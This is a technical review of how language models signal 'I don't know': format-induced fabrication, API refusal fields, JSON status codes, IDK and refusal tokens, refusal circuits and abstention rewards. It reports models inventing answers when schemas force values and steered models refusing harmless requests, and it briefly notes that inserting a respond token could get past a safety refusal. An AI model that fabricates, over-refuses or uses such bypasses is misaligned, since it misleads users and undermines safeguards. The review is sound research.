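*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the output format alone changes a model's honesty. Thirteen models read social media posts that showed engagement counts (for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies) but no reply text, and had to describe how people had reacted. The three formats were a few sentences of prose, JSON in which every field accepted null or "insufficient_evidence", and JSON that required a value in every field. The table gives the share of model responses that described a reaction anyway.

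| Model | Prose | JSON with a way to abstain | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 abstained almost perfectly except when the format didn't allow it. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it broke the format. In all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields, which a receiving program would treat as a parsing error. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials.

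Haiku and Opus could do this because the schema was given only in the prompt. For five of the open models, Usman also enforced the schema with constrained decoding. All five fabricated answers in every trial, even when the grammar permitted "insufficient_evidence" or null. In about 200 trials, they never abstained on the overall sentiment, the main themes or the quoted reaction. They could produce the marker, since they abstained on the level of controversy twelve times, after filling in the other fields.

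One objection is that 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval, so calling the reaction positive isn't pure invention. This may be why Sonnet did it so often in prose. Usman's second set of inputs, support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, is less open to this objection. GPT-5.5 again went from 0% in the first two formats to 100% in the third, where it chose a sentiment such as "frustrated" from the fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because it could write "no quote available" in that field, although a program might then display this as the customer's words.

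Usman ran between 20 and 53 trials for each model and format, which is enough to establish a jump from 2% to 100% but not small differences between models. An instruction not to infer sentiment also lost its effect in the required format for four of six models, though with only ten trials each.

In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English or Korean with a list of ten tools. The models had to name the right tool, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. To isolate the effect of enforcing this format, Lee kept the prompt identical and either let the models write freely or restricted their output to one of the ten names or "None". The restriction clearly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. It improved the choice of tools in all six.

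A grammar also ends the output early, so Lee added a condition in which the models wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in English, switching from this condition to the full grammar restriction reduced correct abstentions from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%. Across the study, the restriction turned 698 wrong abstention answers into right ones, but 545 of these had previously contained no readable answer.

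Lee also measured how much of the model's probability the grammar forbade. Below about 48%, this share didn't predict the harm to an individual answer, but above that the harm rose steeply. The mask in the invented bank example removes at least 90%, which is well inside the harmful range. Lee's largest model has 4 billion parameters, and a larger one may put more of its probability on "None".

Enforcing a schema has less effect on whether the values are correct than on whether the JSON is valid. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of three models by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. A program that checks only whether the JSON is valid will therefore accept many wrong values.

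### Refusal fields, stop reasons and error flags

A fixed JSON schema has no place for a refusal message, so OpenAI added a separate `refusal` field. Programs can use it to detect that the model refused an unsafe request, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. They should also check `finish_reason`, where "length" means the output reached its size limit and "content_filter" means a filter interrupted it. The JSON reliably matches the schema only if the model did not refuse and the output was not interrupted.

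OpenAI's `refusal` field covers policy refusals but not abstentions. In a forum post, *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a developer asked OpenAI to extend it to cases such as an image with nothing to see in it. The field can also miss a policy refusal. Another post, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, shows the older GPT-4o-mini responding "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The model wrote this as ordinary text, so `refusal` was null and `finish_reason` was "stop", the code for a normal ending.

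Anthropic's API returns a `stop_reason` with every successful response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values:

- `end_turn`: the model finished normally
- `max_tokens`: the output reached the limit set in the request
- `model_context_window_exceeded`: the output filled the model's remaining space
- `stop_sequence`: the model wrote a phrase that the developer had chosen as a stopping point
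- `tool_use`: the model is calling a tool
- `pause_turn`: a series of tool calls on Anthropic's servers reached its limit
- `refusal`: a safety classifier stopped the response

For a refusal, another field gives the policy category. Anthropic advises developers to retry the refused request on another Claude model, which usually works, so a refusal isn't evidence that the information is missing. The response "I couldn't find the balance" has the stop reason `end_turn`, as does a response with the correct balance. Claude also sometimes returns an empty response with `end_turn`, typically after a tool result, because it treats its turn as complete. A program could mistake that empty response for "nothing found".

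Google's equivalent is `finishReason`. Most of the values in Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* concern blocked content, with separate codes for safety violations, forbidden terms, sensitive personal information and possible copyright violations. Others mark a normal stop, a length limit or an invalid function call. A newer value, `MODEL_ARMOR`, means the Model Armor filter blocked the response. If `finishReason` is empty, the model hasn't stopped generating text.

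The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets models call tools offered by a server, such as database queries. Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), if a call fails, the server can return a result with `isError` set to true. The MCP specification (2025) applies this flag to API failures, invalid inputs and "business logic errors". MCP's *Errors* distinguishes these from protocol errors, which never reach the model. An MCP proposal argues for reporting invalid inputs through the flag, because a model that can read the error can often correct its request.

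| Field | What it marks | What sets it | Value for "no information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `refusal` | A safety refusal | The model or OpenAI's safety system | None |
| Anthropic's `stop_reason` | Why the output ended | The API, with safety classifiers setting `refusal` | None |
| Google Cloud's `finishReason` | Why the output ended | The API and its content filters | None |
| Model Context Protocol's `isError` | A failed tool call | The tool's server | None |

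The `isError` flag comes closest to marking a missing answer, because a server's developer could report an unknown account as a business logic error. But another developer might return an empty list with `isError` set to false. The people-search service reported success when it found zero records for "vice_president", and a server that passed on its result would probably report success too.

A provider's software can count tokens and record that a filter was triggered, but it can't detect whether the model had enough evidence for an answer. That information has to come from the model or the tools, so a developer who wants it in a fixed form has to add it to the schema.

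### Absent keys, nulls and empty values

JSON has several ways to show that a value is missing, and each has more than one possible meaning.

| JSON | What it contains | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| `{}` | No key for the field | Nobody looked for the value, or a program dropped the empty field |
| `{"middle_name": null}` | A key with an explicit null | The customer has no middle name, or it is unknown |
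| `{"middle_name": ""}` | Text with no characters | The customer has no middle name, or left the box blank |
| `{"transactions": []}` | A list with no items | There were no transactions, or the search failed silently |

Programs often blur these distinctions. In Python, for example, `record.get("balance")` returns None both when the key is absent and when its value is null. Other software treats the two differently when it shouldn't. One developer reported in *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null* that a Google service meant to accept OpenAI's format couldn't handle a null `refusal`, so the developer had to remove the key from each message before sending it back.

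Researchers also disagree about how to score an absent key. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, Ferguson's team treats it as a third state, separate from a value and a null. They count an omission when the document contains a value but the model leaves out the key, and a hallucination when the correct output is null but the model gives a value. In LlamaIndex's unrelated benchmark of the same name, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) score an absent key as a null. This is simpler, but it gives a model credit for leaving a field blank when it may never have considered that field.

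For *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset on a metal-coating process, a language model extracted the data from scientific articles. The model sometimes left out a field, and the output didn't show whether the article hadn't discussed that property or the model had missed it.

OpenAI's schemas avoid absent keys by requiring every field. Developers can make a value optional by allowing null as well as the usual type, but a null is as ambiguous as an absent key. They can also easily allow null in one part of a schema and forbid it in another. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a temperature unit can be a string or null, but the list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". Null would be invalid there under the JSON Schema standard, although OpenAI's software may accept it.

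Forms are a common practical case of missing answers because many of their boxes are blank. Zhang and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on handwritten maternity records from South Africa. The lowest hallucination rate was 6%, for GPT-5.4. When the models couldn't read an entry, they left the field blank, guessed or invented something instead of flagging it. A blank in the output could therefore mean that the nurse wrote nothing or that the model couldn't read the entry. Only the second case requires someone to check the original record.

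Without an agreed marker for a missing answer, the receiving program has to recognise many different ones. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) describes software that extracts figures from companies' sustainability reports. Its strictest check counts a response as null if it is empty, reads "n/a", "none" or "NaN", starts with "ERROR:", contains only such markers inside JSON, or matches one of 20 refusal patterns. The check finds many missing answers, but it counts both a failed connection and a figure the company never published as null.

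### A status beside each value

A reason code next to each value removes much of this ambiguity. This schema is for a single balance:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "balance": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["answered"]},
            "value": {"type": "number"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "value"],
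          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "status": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["not_found", "not_permitted", "source_failed", "unknown"]
            },
            "value": {"type": "null"}
          },
          "required": ["status", "value"],
          "additionalProperties": false
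        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["balance"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `anyOf` allows two alternatives, much like an option type. An answer must include a number, and every other status must be paired with null, so the output can't combine "not_found" with a balance of zero.

| Status | Meaning for the balance | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `answered` | The service returned a balance, which may be zero | Use the value |
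| `not_found` | The service worked but has no such account | Check the account number |
| `not_permitted` | The service denied access, or a rule forbids disclosure | Ask someone with the right permissions |
| `source_failed` | The service timed out or returned unreadable data | Try again |
| `unknown` | The model never queried the service, or can't tell which case applies | Run the query or ask a person |

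OpenAI's software writes the fields in the order the schema lists them, so the model has to choose the status first, as with the `retrieval_status` line. Once it has written "source_failed", the grammar allows only null, so the mask that forced a number in the earlier example now prevents one. The mask also restricts the choice of status. The software takes any probability the model gave to an apology and divides it among the five codes in proportion to the probability each already had. The prompt therefore has to define each code. Usman's open models might still write "answered" every time, although that experiment put the option to abstain inside each value and had no status field before it.

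Ordinary software should set some of the status codes instead of the model. For example, it can write "source_failed" when a tool returns `isError` or the request times out. The receiving program should also check the provider's stop reason before it reads any status, because a safety refusal or a length limit may leave the JSON incomplete or missing.

Providers may also reject a larger schema. The schema above has five properties for a single balance. When Ferguson and colleagues switched from putting schemas in the prompt to using the providers' structured output modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid output in 62% of attempts when placed in the prompt. A developer with hundreds of fields may need to split them across several requests.

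Models can also choose the wrong code. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, tested ten models on 3,182 questions about products in online shopping broadcasts, after removing or contradicting some of the evidence. Each reply had an answer, a field for whether the model abstained and one of four evidence states:

- "supported", if the evidence was complete
- "missing", if a source was absent but the rest was enough
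- "insufficient", if the rest was not enough
- "conflict", if the sources contradicted each other

The model that chose the right answer most often, 86.83% of the time, gave the right evidence state for only 38.50% of the questions.

That result is less alarming than it looks, because in 1,720 of the questions a source was missing but the answer was still available. A model that labelled all of these "supported" could get at most 46% of the states right, even if it never answered without enough evidence. Confusing "supported" with "missing" does little harm, since the program should use the answer in both cases, but labelling an "insufficient" case "supported" would let an unsupported answer through. A single accuracy figure for a status field doesn't distinguish these errors, so developers should count how often the model confuses each pair of codes and give most weight to confusions that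 would change what the program does next.

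## A dedicated "I don't know" token in the model's vocabulary

A status code such as "source_failed" is ordinary text whose meaning depends on the schema or prompt that defines it. Researchers have also tried adding a token that means only "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary.

A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can write. Adding a token is easy, but the model must then be trained to link it to missing knowledge. Words like "unknown" have other uses, as in "the tomb of the unknown soldier", so a program that searches for them will sometimes mistake an ordinary answer for a missing one. The new token doesn't appear in ordinary text, so a program can identify it by its number in the vocabulary.

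The program can also read the token's probability when the model writes something else. Suppose a model completing "Paris is the capital of" gives "Germany" a probability of 45% and the new token 40%. The model would probably write "Germany", but a program designed to be cautious could discard that answer. The program would have to read the probability before applying any schema, because a schema that allows only country names would set the new token's probability to zero.

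### How training moves probability to the token

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an IDK token to existing models and trained them further on ordinary text. They didn't need labelled questions, because the text already contains the correct next token.

Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct token. Cohen and colleagues move part of that target to IDK whenever the model's top guess is wrong. The part they move is λ:

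λ = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Here p(correct) is the probability the model gave to the correct token, p(top) is the highest probability it gave to any token, and Π is a cap, which they set to 0.5. The loss is then:

loss = −(1 − λ) log p(correct) − λ log p(IDK)

If the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 15%, λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.15/0.60), or 0.375.

| Token | Model's probability | Ordinary target | Target with IDK |
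|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| France | 15% | 100% | 62.5% |
| IDK | almost 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All others | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Each training step moves the probabilities a little towards the target, so "Germany" loses probability while "France" and IDK gain it. The cap keeps at least half of the target on the correct token, so IDK never becomes a better prediction than the right answer. If "France" is already the top guess, λ is zero and the loss includes an extra term, −log(1 − p(IDK)), which penalises any probability on IDK. Without these two safeguards, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

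λ, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the top guess. If the correct token is "France" and a model gives "Germany" 95% and "France" 1%, λ is 0.49, even though the model is hardly uncertain. λ is only 0.08 when the model spreads its probability over many countries, with 6% on its top guess and 5% on "France". The training therefore teaches the model to use IDK where it would be badly wrong, which is more useful to a receiving program than a sign of uncertainty.

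But a wrong prediction doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. After "Paris is", the text might continue with "a", "the" or "beautiful", and no knowledge of Paris would let the model predict which. Cohen and colleagues suggest that future versions could apply the method only to tokens such as names.

### Fewer wrong answers, and some lost ones

Cohen and colleagues trained BERT, Mistral 7B and several Pythia models, then tested them on facts phrased as sentences to complete. They define precision as the share of given answers that are correct, and recall as the share of all questions answered correctly. The original Mistral answers everything, so its precision and recall are equal. The table compares the original Mistral with the IDK version and with semantic entropy, which samples several replies, groups them by meaning and abstains unless more than half fall into one group.

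| Test | Original: both | IDK: precision | IDK: recall | Semantic entropy: precision | Semantic entropy: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 70.1% | 38.9% |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2% | 88.5% | 65.5% | 88.0% | 65.4% |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8% | 72.0% | 44.3% | 70.2% | 44.5% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |

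Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small, which is true on TriviaQA but not on PopQA. On 1,000 PopQA questions, the original model would give 355 correct answers and 645 wrong ones. The IDK version would give 205 correct and about 57 wrong, and abstain on the other 738. It avoids roughly four wrong answers for each correct one it loses, but it answers only 26% of the questions.

Semantic entropy performs nearly as well as the IDK token on every test except PopQA. It requires no extra training, but the model has to answer each question several times. With the IDK token, the model answers only once, after extra training on about a billion tokens.

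The token also misses some abstentions. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the IDK-trained Mistral's incorrect completions and found that 16% were abstentions in words, such as "unknown" or "mystery". A program that checks only for the token would accept these words as answers. In long texts, the token could appear at any of hundreds of positions, so the researchers had the software ignore it when they tested the model on summaries. IDK therefore suits a blank that takes a single fact. Training also failed on the two smallest Pythia models, partly because IDK's initial probability was so low that the computer rounded it to zero.

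Related methods attach the marker to a complete answer. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) trains confidence tokens on whether the model's answers were correct, and a program can reject answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to tag each answer "sure" or "unsure" after giving it.

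*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of abstention training comes largely from models getting better at answering, not at deciding when to abstain. That doesn't explain the IDK results, because the IDK version gave no more correct answers than the original model on any of the five tests. Mistral also improved little on average when Cohen and colleagues trained it on the same text without IDK.

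*Large Decision Models* (2026) compares a trained and an untrained rejection option, each of which sends doubtful questions to a slower reasoning process. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points across five sets of results. The paper's main method, which is simpler and needs no extra training, measures the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's top two answers. Developers should therefore try this method before adding a special token.

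### Refusal tokens and an adjustable threshold

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added a "refuse" or "respond" token to the start of every reply in the training data, so the model learned to write one of them first and continue accordingly. An operator can then set a threshold and have the software write the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds that threshold.

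One of the paper's examples is the question "When did George Orwell write 'The Invisible Man'?" With a low threshold, the reply starts with the refuse token, followed by an explanation that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it starts with the respond token and gives the date as 1952. The operator can switch between these behaviours without retraining the model.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way and tested it on 1,000 requests that it should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. They also trained a version with five refuse tokens, one each for requests that are humanizing (such as asking for the model's opinions), incomplete, indeterminate, unsafe or unsupported. The table shows the results of lowering the threshold to 0.1, either for the single refuse token or for only the humanizing and indeterminate tokens.

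| Tokens | Threshold | Humanizing requests declined | Indeterminate requests declined | Answerable requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five refuse tokens | None | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five refuse tokens | 0.1 for two of them | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| One refuse token | None | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One refuse token | 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

With separate tokens, the model declined more requests of both targeted kinds and wrongly declined about one more of the 379 answerable requests, compared with about 36 more with a single token. The training data also affected the false alarm rate, which was 32.9% with one refuse token and no threshold when the data included no answerable requests that resembled the refused ones.

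The categories overlap, though. A model might decline to recommend a share because it has no current prices, can't see the customer's portfolio or shouldn't give financial advice, but one token can record only one of these reasons. When Jain and colleagues suppressed the humanizing token, the model still declined many of those requests under other tokens. None of the five tokens is for an ordinary factual question whose answer the model doesn't know, which is the case IDK was designed for.

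Jain and colleagues warn that the token doesn't guarantee a matching reply. In a setup with a single refuse token, they compared the token with a second model's label for the text that followed it.

| Opening token | Text declines | Text answers | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 97% |
| Respond | 46 | 277 | 86% |

About one in seven replies marked "respond" was a refusal, which a program might store as an answer. The judge disagreed with human labels on about 9% of a sample, more than the 5.5% of replies where the token and text disagreed, so some of these mismatches may be the judge's errors. Many of the 29 replies marked as refusals but judged to be answers began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, then summarised the evidence.

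The token's probability isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model will decline either. The predicted and actual refusal rates differed by 0.27 on average, or 0.23 after a simple correction. An operator should therefore choose T by testing it on typical requests. This takes little compute because the model only has to produce the first token of each reply.

Jain and colleagues say API users shouldn't have access to the respond token, because a user who could insert it at the start of a reply might get past a safety refusal. A provider could remove the token from users' text and still report its probability in a read-only field.

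### A state that models may already have

These methods create a marker through training, but models may already have an internal state that serves a similar purpose. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the model something. When the model recognises a name, other features activate and suppress this group. Itai and colleagues call this a default refusal circuit.

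When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. It answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. They then repeated the Batkin question while artificially activating the "known answer" features, and Claude named a seemingly random sport.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named one he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. The account is also incomplete, since activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the model's normal activity to have an effect.

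*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) proposes a more general account, in which the model abstains if an internal confidence signal falls below a threshold. It measures an LLM's confidence in its answers when it can't abstain, then uses these measurements to model when the LLM abstains if allowed to.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the tendency to abstain just before a reply begins. They collected 17 tokens that often open an abstention, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot". They then calculated a margin from the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

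margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of the 17 tokens

A negative margin means the model's most likely abstaining token is more probable than its most likely answering token. For one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one.

Across ten models and three sets of questions, the sign of the margin matched whether the full reply answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions began like an answer and then abstained. The margin is a less reliable guide to whether a model should abstain, since its sign indicated an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

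To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues used adjustable gates to identify the small share of each network's parts, typically about 5%, that most affected the margin. The parts that promote answering act mostly in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false alarms from 32.0% to 41.5%.

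A small classifier that reads these parts separately raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points to 81.4%, mostly by lowering false alarms to 12.7%. Half of the questions were unanswerable, so these figures imply that the classifier still allowed answers to about 24% of the unanswerable ones.

The tests contained no requests that a safety rule forbids. "I" and "Sorry" can each begin either a policy refusal or an abstention, and "I" can also begin an answer. The margin therefore lacks the IDK token's main advantage of having only one meaning.

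### Telling abstention from policy refusal

Itai and colleagues compared ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety as reasons for abstaining, using their pairs of questions about each. For each reason, they subtracted a model's average internal activity on the answerable questions from its average on the questions that called for abstention. The result is a direction, which researchers can add to the model's activity to encourage abstention or subtract to discourage it. When asked "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, its response was a question about which bill the user meant.

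The directions overlapped only slightly. Cosine similarity was 0.190 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and safety. The cosine similarity between random directions in this model typically differs from zero by about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real. But it is much smaller than the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found between missing knowledge and safety.

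The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Son's team used the same template for both kinds of refusal, such as "How can I find the phone number for...", and kept only sets in which all six models declined both questions. Itai's team drew knowledge questions and harmful instructions from unrelated collections. Son's team also reported the layer with the greatest overlap, while Itai's team compared the directions that affected abstention most, which came from different layers.

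Even a small overlap can have side effects. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model was initially unsure, but when they subtracted the safety direction, it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. This is a single example, but across their tests, changing the safety direction also affected how often the model abstained for the other two reasons. Developers who reduce a model's unnecessary safety refusals should therefore check whether it also fabricates more.

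The overlap also makes detectors less specific. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safety refusals from matching answerable questions. When applied to questions about missing knowledge, it was right 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on missing knowledge was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety, where guessing would give 50%. A detector built for safety refusals may therefore also flag many ordinary missing answers. To tell the two apart, a developer would need to train the detector on both, with a separate label for each.

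*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds that different directions also produce different styles of refusal. The stated reason for a refusal can even have no basis in fact. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), activating a set of safety-related features made Gemma 2 9B decline 8 of 50 harmless requests. It refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling language learning "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Activating other features made it decline 7 of the 50, for example by saying that a language model can't personally learn. Activating random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. This suggests one way an unfaithful refusal could arise, which is that the activity that produces safety wording is present even though the request is safe.

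Users of closed models can't check for this, because all of these measurements require access to the model's internal activity, and an API returns only output. Son and colleagues note that studying closed models would require indirect signs of refusal in that output. If an API reported the probabilities of the opening tokens, a program could calculate a rough version of the 17-token margin, but it couldn't distinguish a policy refusal from an abstention that begins with the same word. Only the provider can add an IDK token to a closed model or report its probability, and the refusal and stop-reason fields from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no value for "I don't know".

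## Rewarding abstention during training

A special token or a status field gives a model a way to abstain, but whether it does depends largely on what its developers reward during training. The reward for a reply usually comes from a prediction of what people would prefer or from an automatic check of the answer, and both can give "I don't know" a lower reward than an attempted answer.

### Why "I don't know" loses

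Developers collect preferences by showing people two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, to match people's choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose someone asks when a little-known bridge opened. One reply gives an invented year, 1931, and the other is "I don't know". Raters who don't look up the bridge can't tell that the year is false. If 70% of them choose the reply with the invented year, the reward model will score it 0.85 points above the abstention, and reinforcement learning will make invented answers more common.

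There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, suggest that preference data may contain few refusals or give them no credit, but they don't test this. The survey by Wen and colleagues cites an experiment in which phrases of doubt made users less willing to accept a system's responses, which fits the idea.

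Preferences can also favour abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences that took abstentions into account, and the model's abstention rate on factual questions rose from 6.0% to 30.7%. These preferences came from the model's own repeated answers, not from human ratings, so the result doesn't show what human raters want.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Guessing is therefore better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Many tests score models the same way.

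OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has included both sides of this conflict since its first version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that version's default behaviours, including "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" and "Express uncertainty". The October 2025 version again gives usefulness as a goal alongside safety (OpenAI, 2025). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the Spec, which by then had defaults on honesty and factuality.

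These aims are compatible when the model can answer correctly. When it can't, a specific date can seem more helpful than "I don't know" until the user checks it. A default such as "Express uncertainty" also doesn't specify how many correct answers a developer should give up to avoid one wrong answer, and a training reward must set this number.

### Adding problems that have no answer

Song and colleagues measured how a correctness reward affects abstention. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had answers. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

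To counter this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting from 1", several answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

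Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The model received a reward of 1 for solving a solvable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model declined to answer after ordinary training and after training with the unanswerable problems included.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems |
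|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model needed a 30% mix to reach similar rates. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five percentage points or less, but it fell by ten points on one set of 40 competition problems.

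The result is least convincing for factual questions, because all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline nearly every factual question would have scored just as well. Reviewers also found faults in about 13% of a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten, so the training may have rewarded some refusals of problems that still had an answer.

This method requires a developer to know in advance which questions are unanswerable. It gives no credit for abstaining on a question that has an answer the model doesn't know.

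### TruthRL's three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, cover that case by scoring every reply the same way, whether or not the question has an answer: 1 if it is correct, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong. They combine this with a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of replies, and software calculates how much better or worse each one did than the rest:

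advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the software sets every advantage to zero.

Suppose a group of four replies consists of one abstention and three wrong answers. The binary reward in the table gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

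| | Binary reward | TruthRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the abstention | −1 | 0 |
| Reward for each wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −1 | −0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.433 |
| Advantage of the abstention | 0 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | 0 | −0.58 |

With the binary reward, the model learns nothing from this group. With the three-valued reward, it learns to abstain more on such questions. The three-valued reward also discourages needless abstention. In a group of three correct answers and one abstention, each correct answer gets +0.58 and the abstention gets −1.73.

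Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the CRAG results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL produces about four fewer correct answers per 100 questions than the binary reward, and 20 fewer wrong ones. Without retrieved passages, the binary reward raised Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3% on average across the four sets, while TruthRL cut them to 20.5% and lost only about one correct answer per 100 questions.

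The TruthRL model also abstained mostly when it should. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained only 2.7% of the time and its accuracy rose slightly. Another model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems after being trained by imitation to write "I don't know" for questions it had repeatedly failed.

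### The abstention trap

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of lowering the reward for abstaining. Suppose a developer worries about too many abstentions and sets the reward for abstaining at −0.99, barely above the −1 for a wrong answer. In the group with one abstention and three wrong answers, the differences from the mean become a hundred times smaller, but so does the standard deviation, so the abstention still gets +1.73 and each wrong answer still gets −0.58.

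The advantages depend only on how many replies get the higher reward. If a group has two different rewards and a share s of its replies gets the higher one, the advantages are:

higher reward: +√((1 − s) / s)

lower reward: −√(s / (1 − s))

With one abstention in four replies, s is 0.25, which gives +1.73 and −0.58 again.

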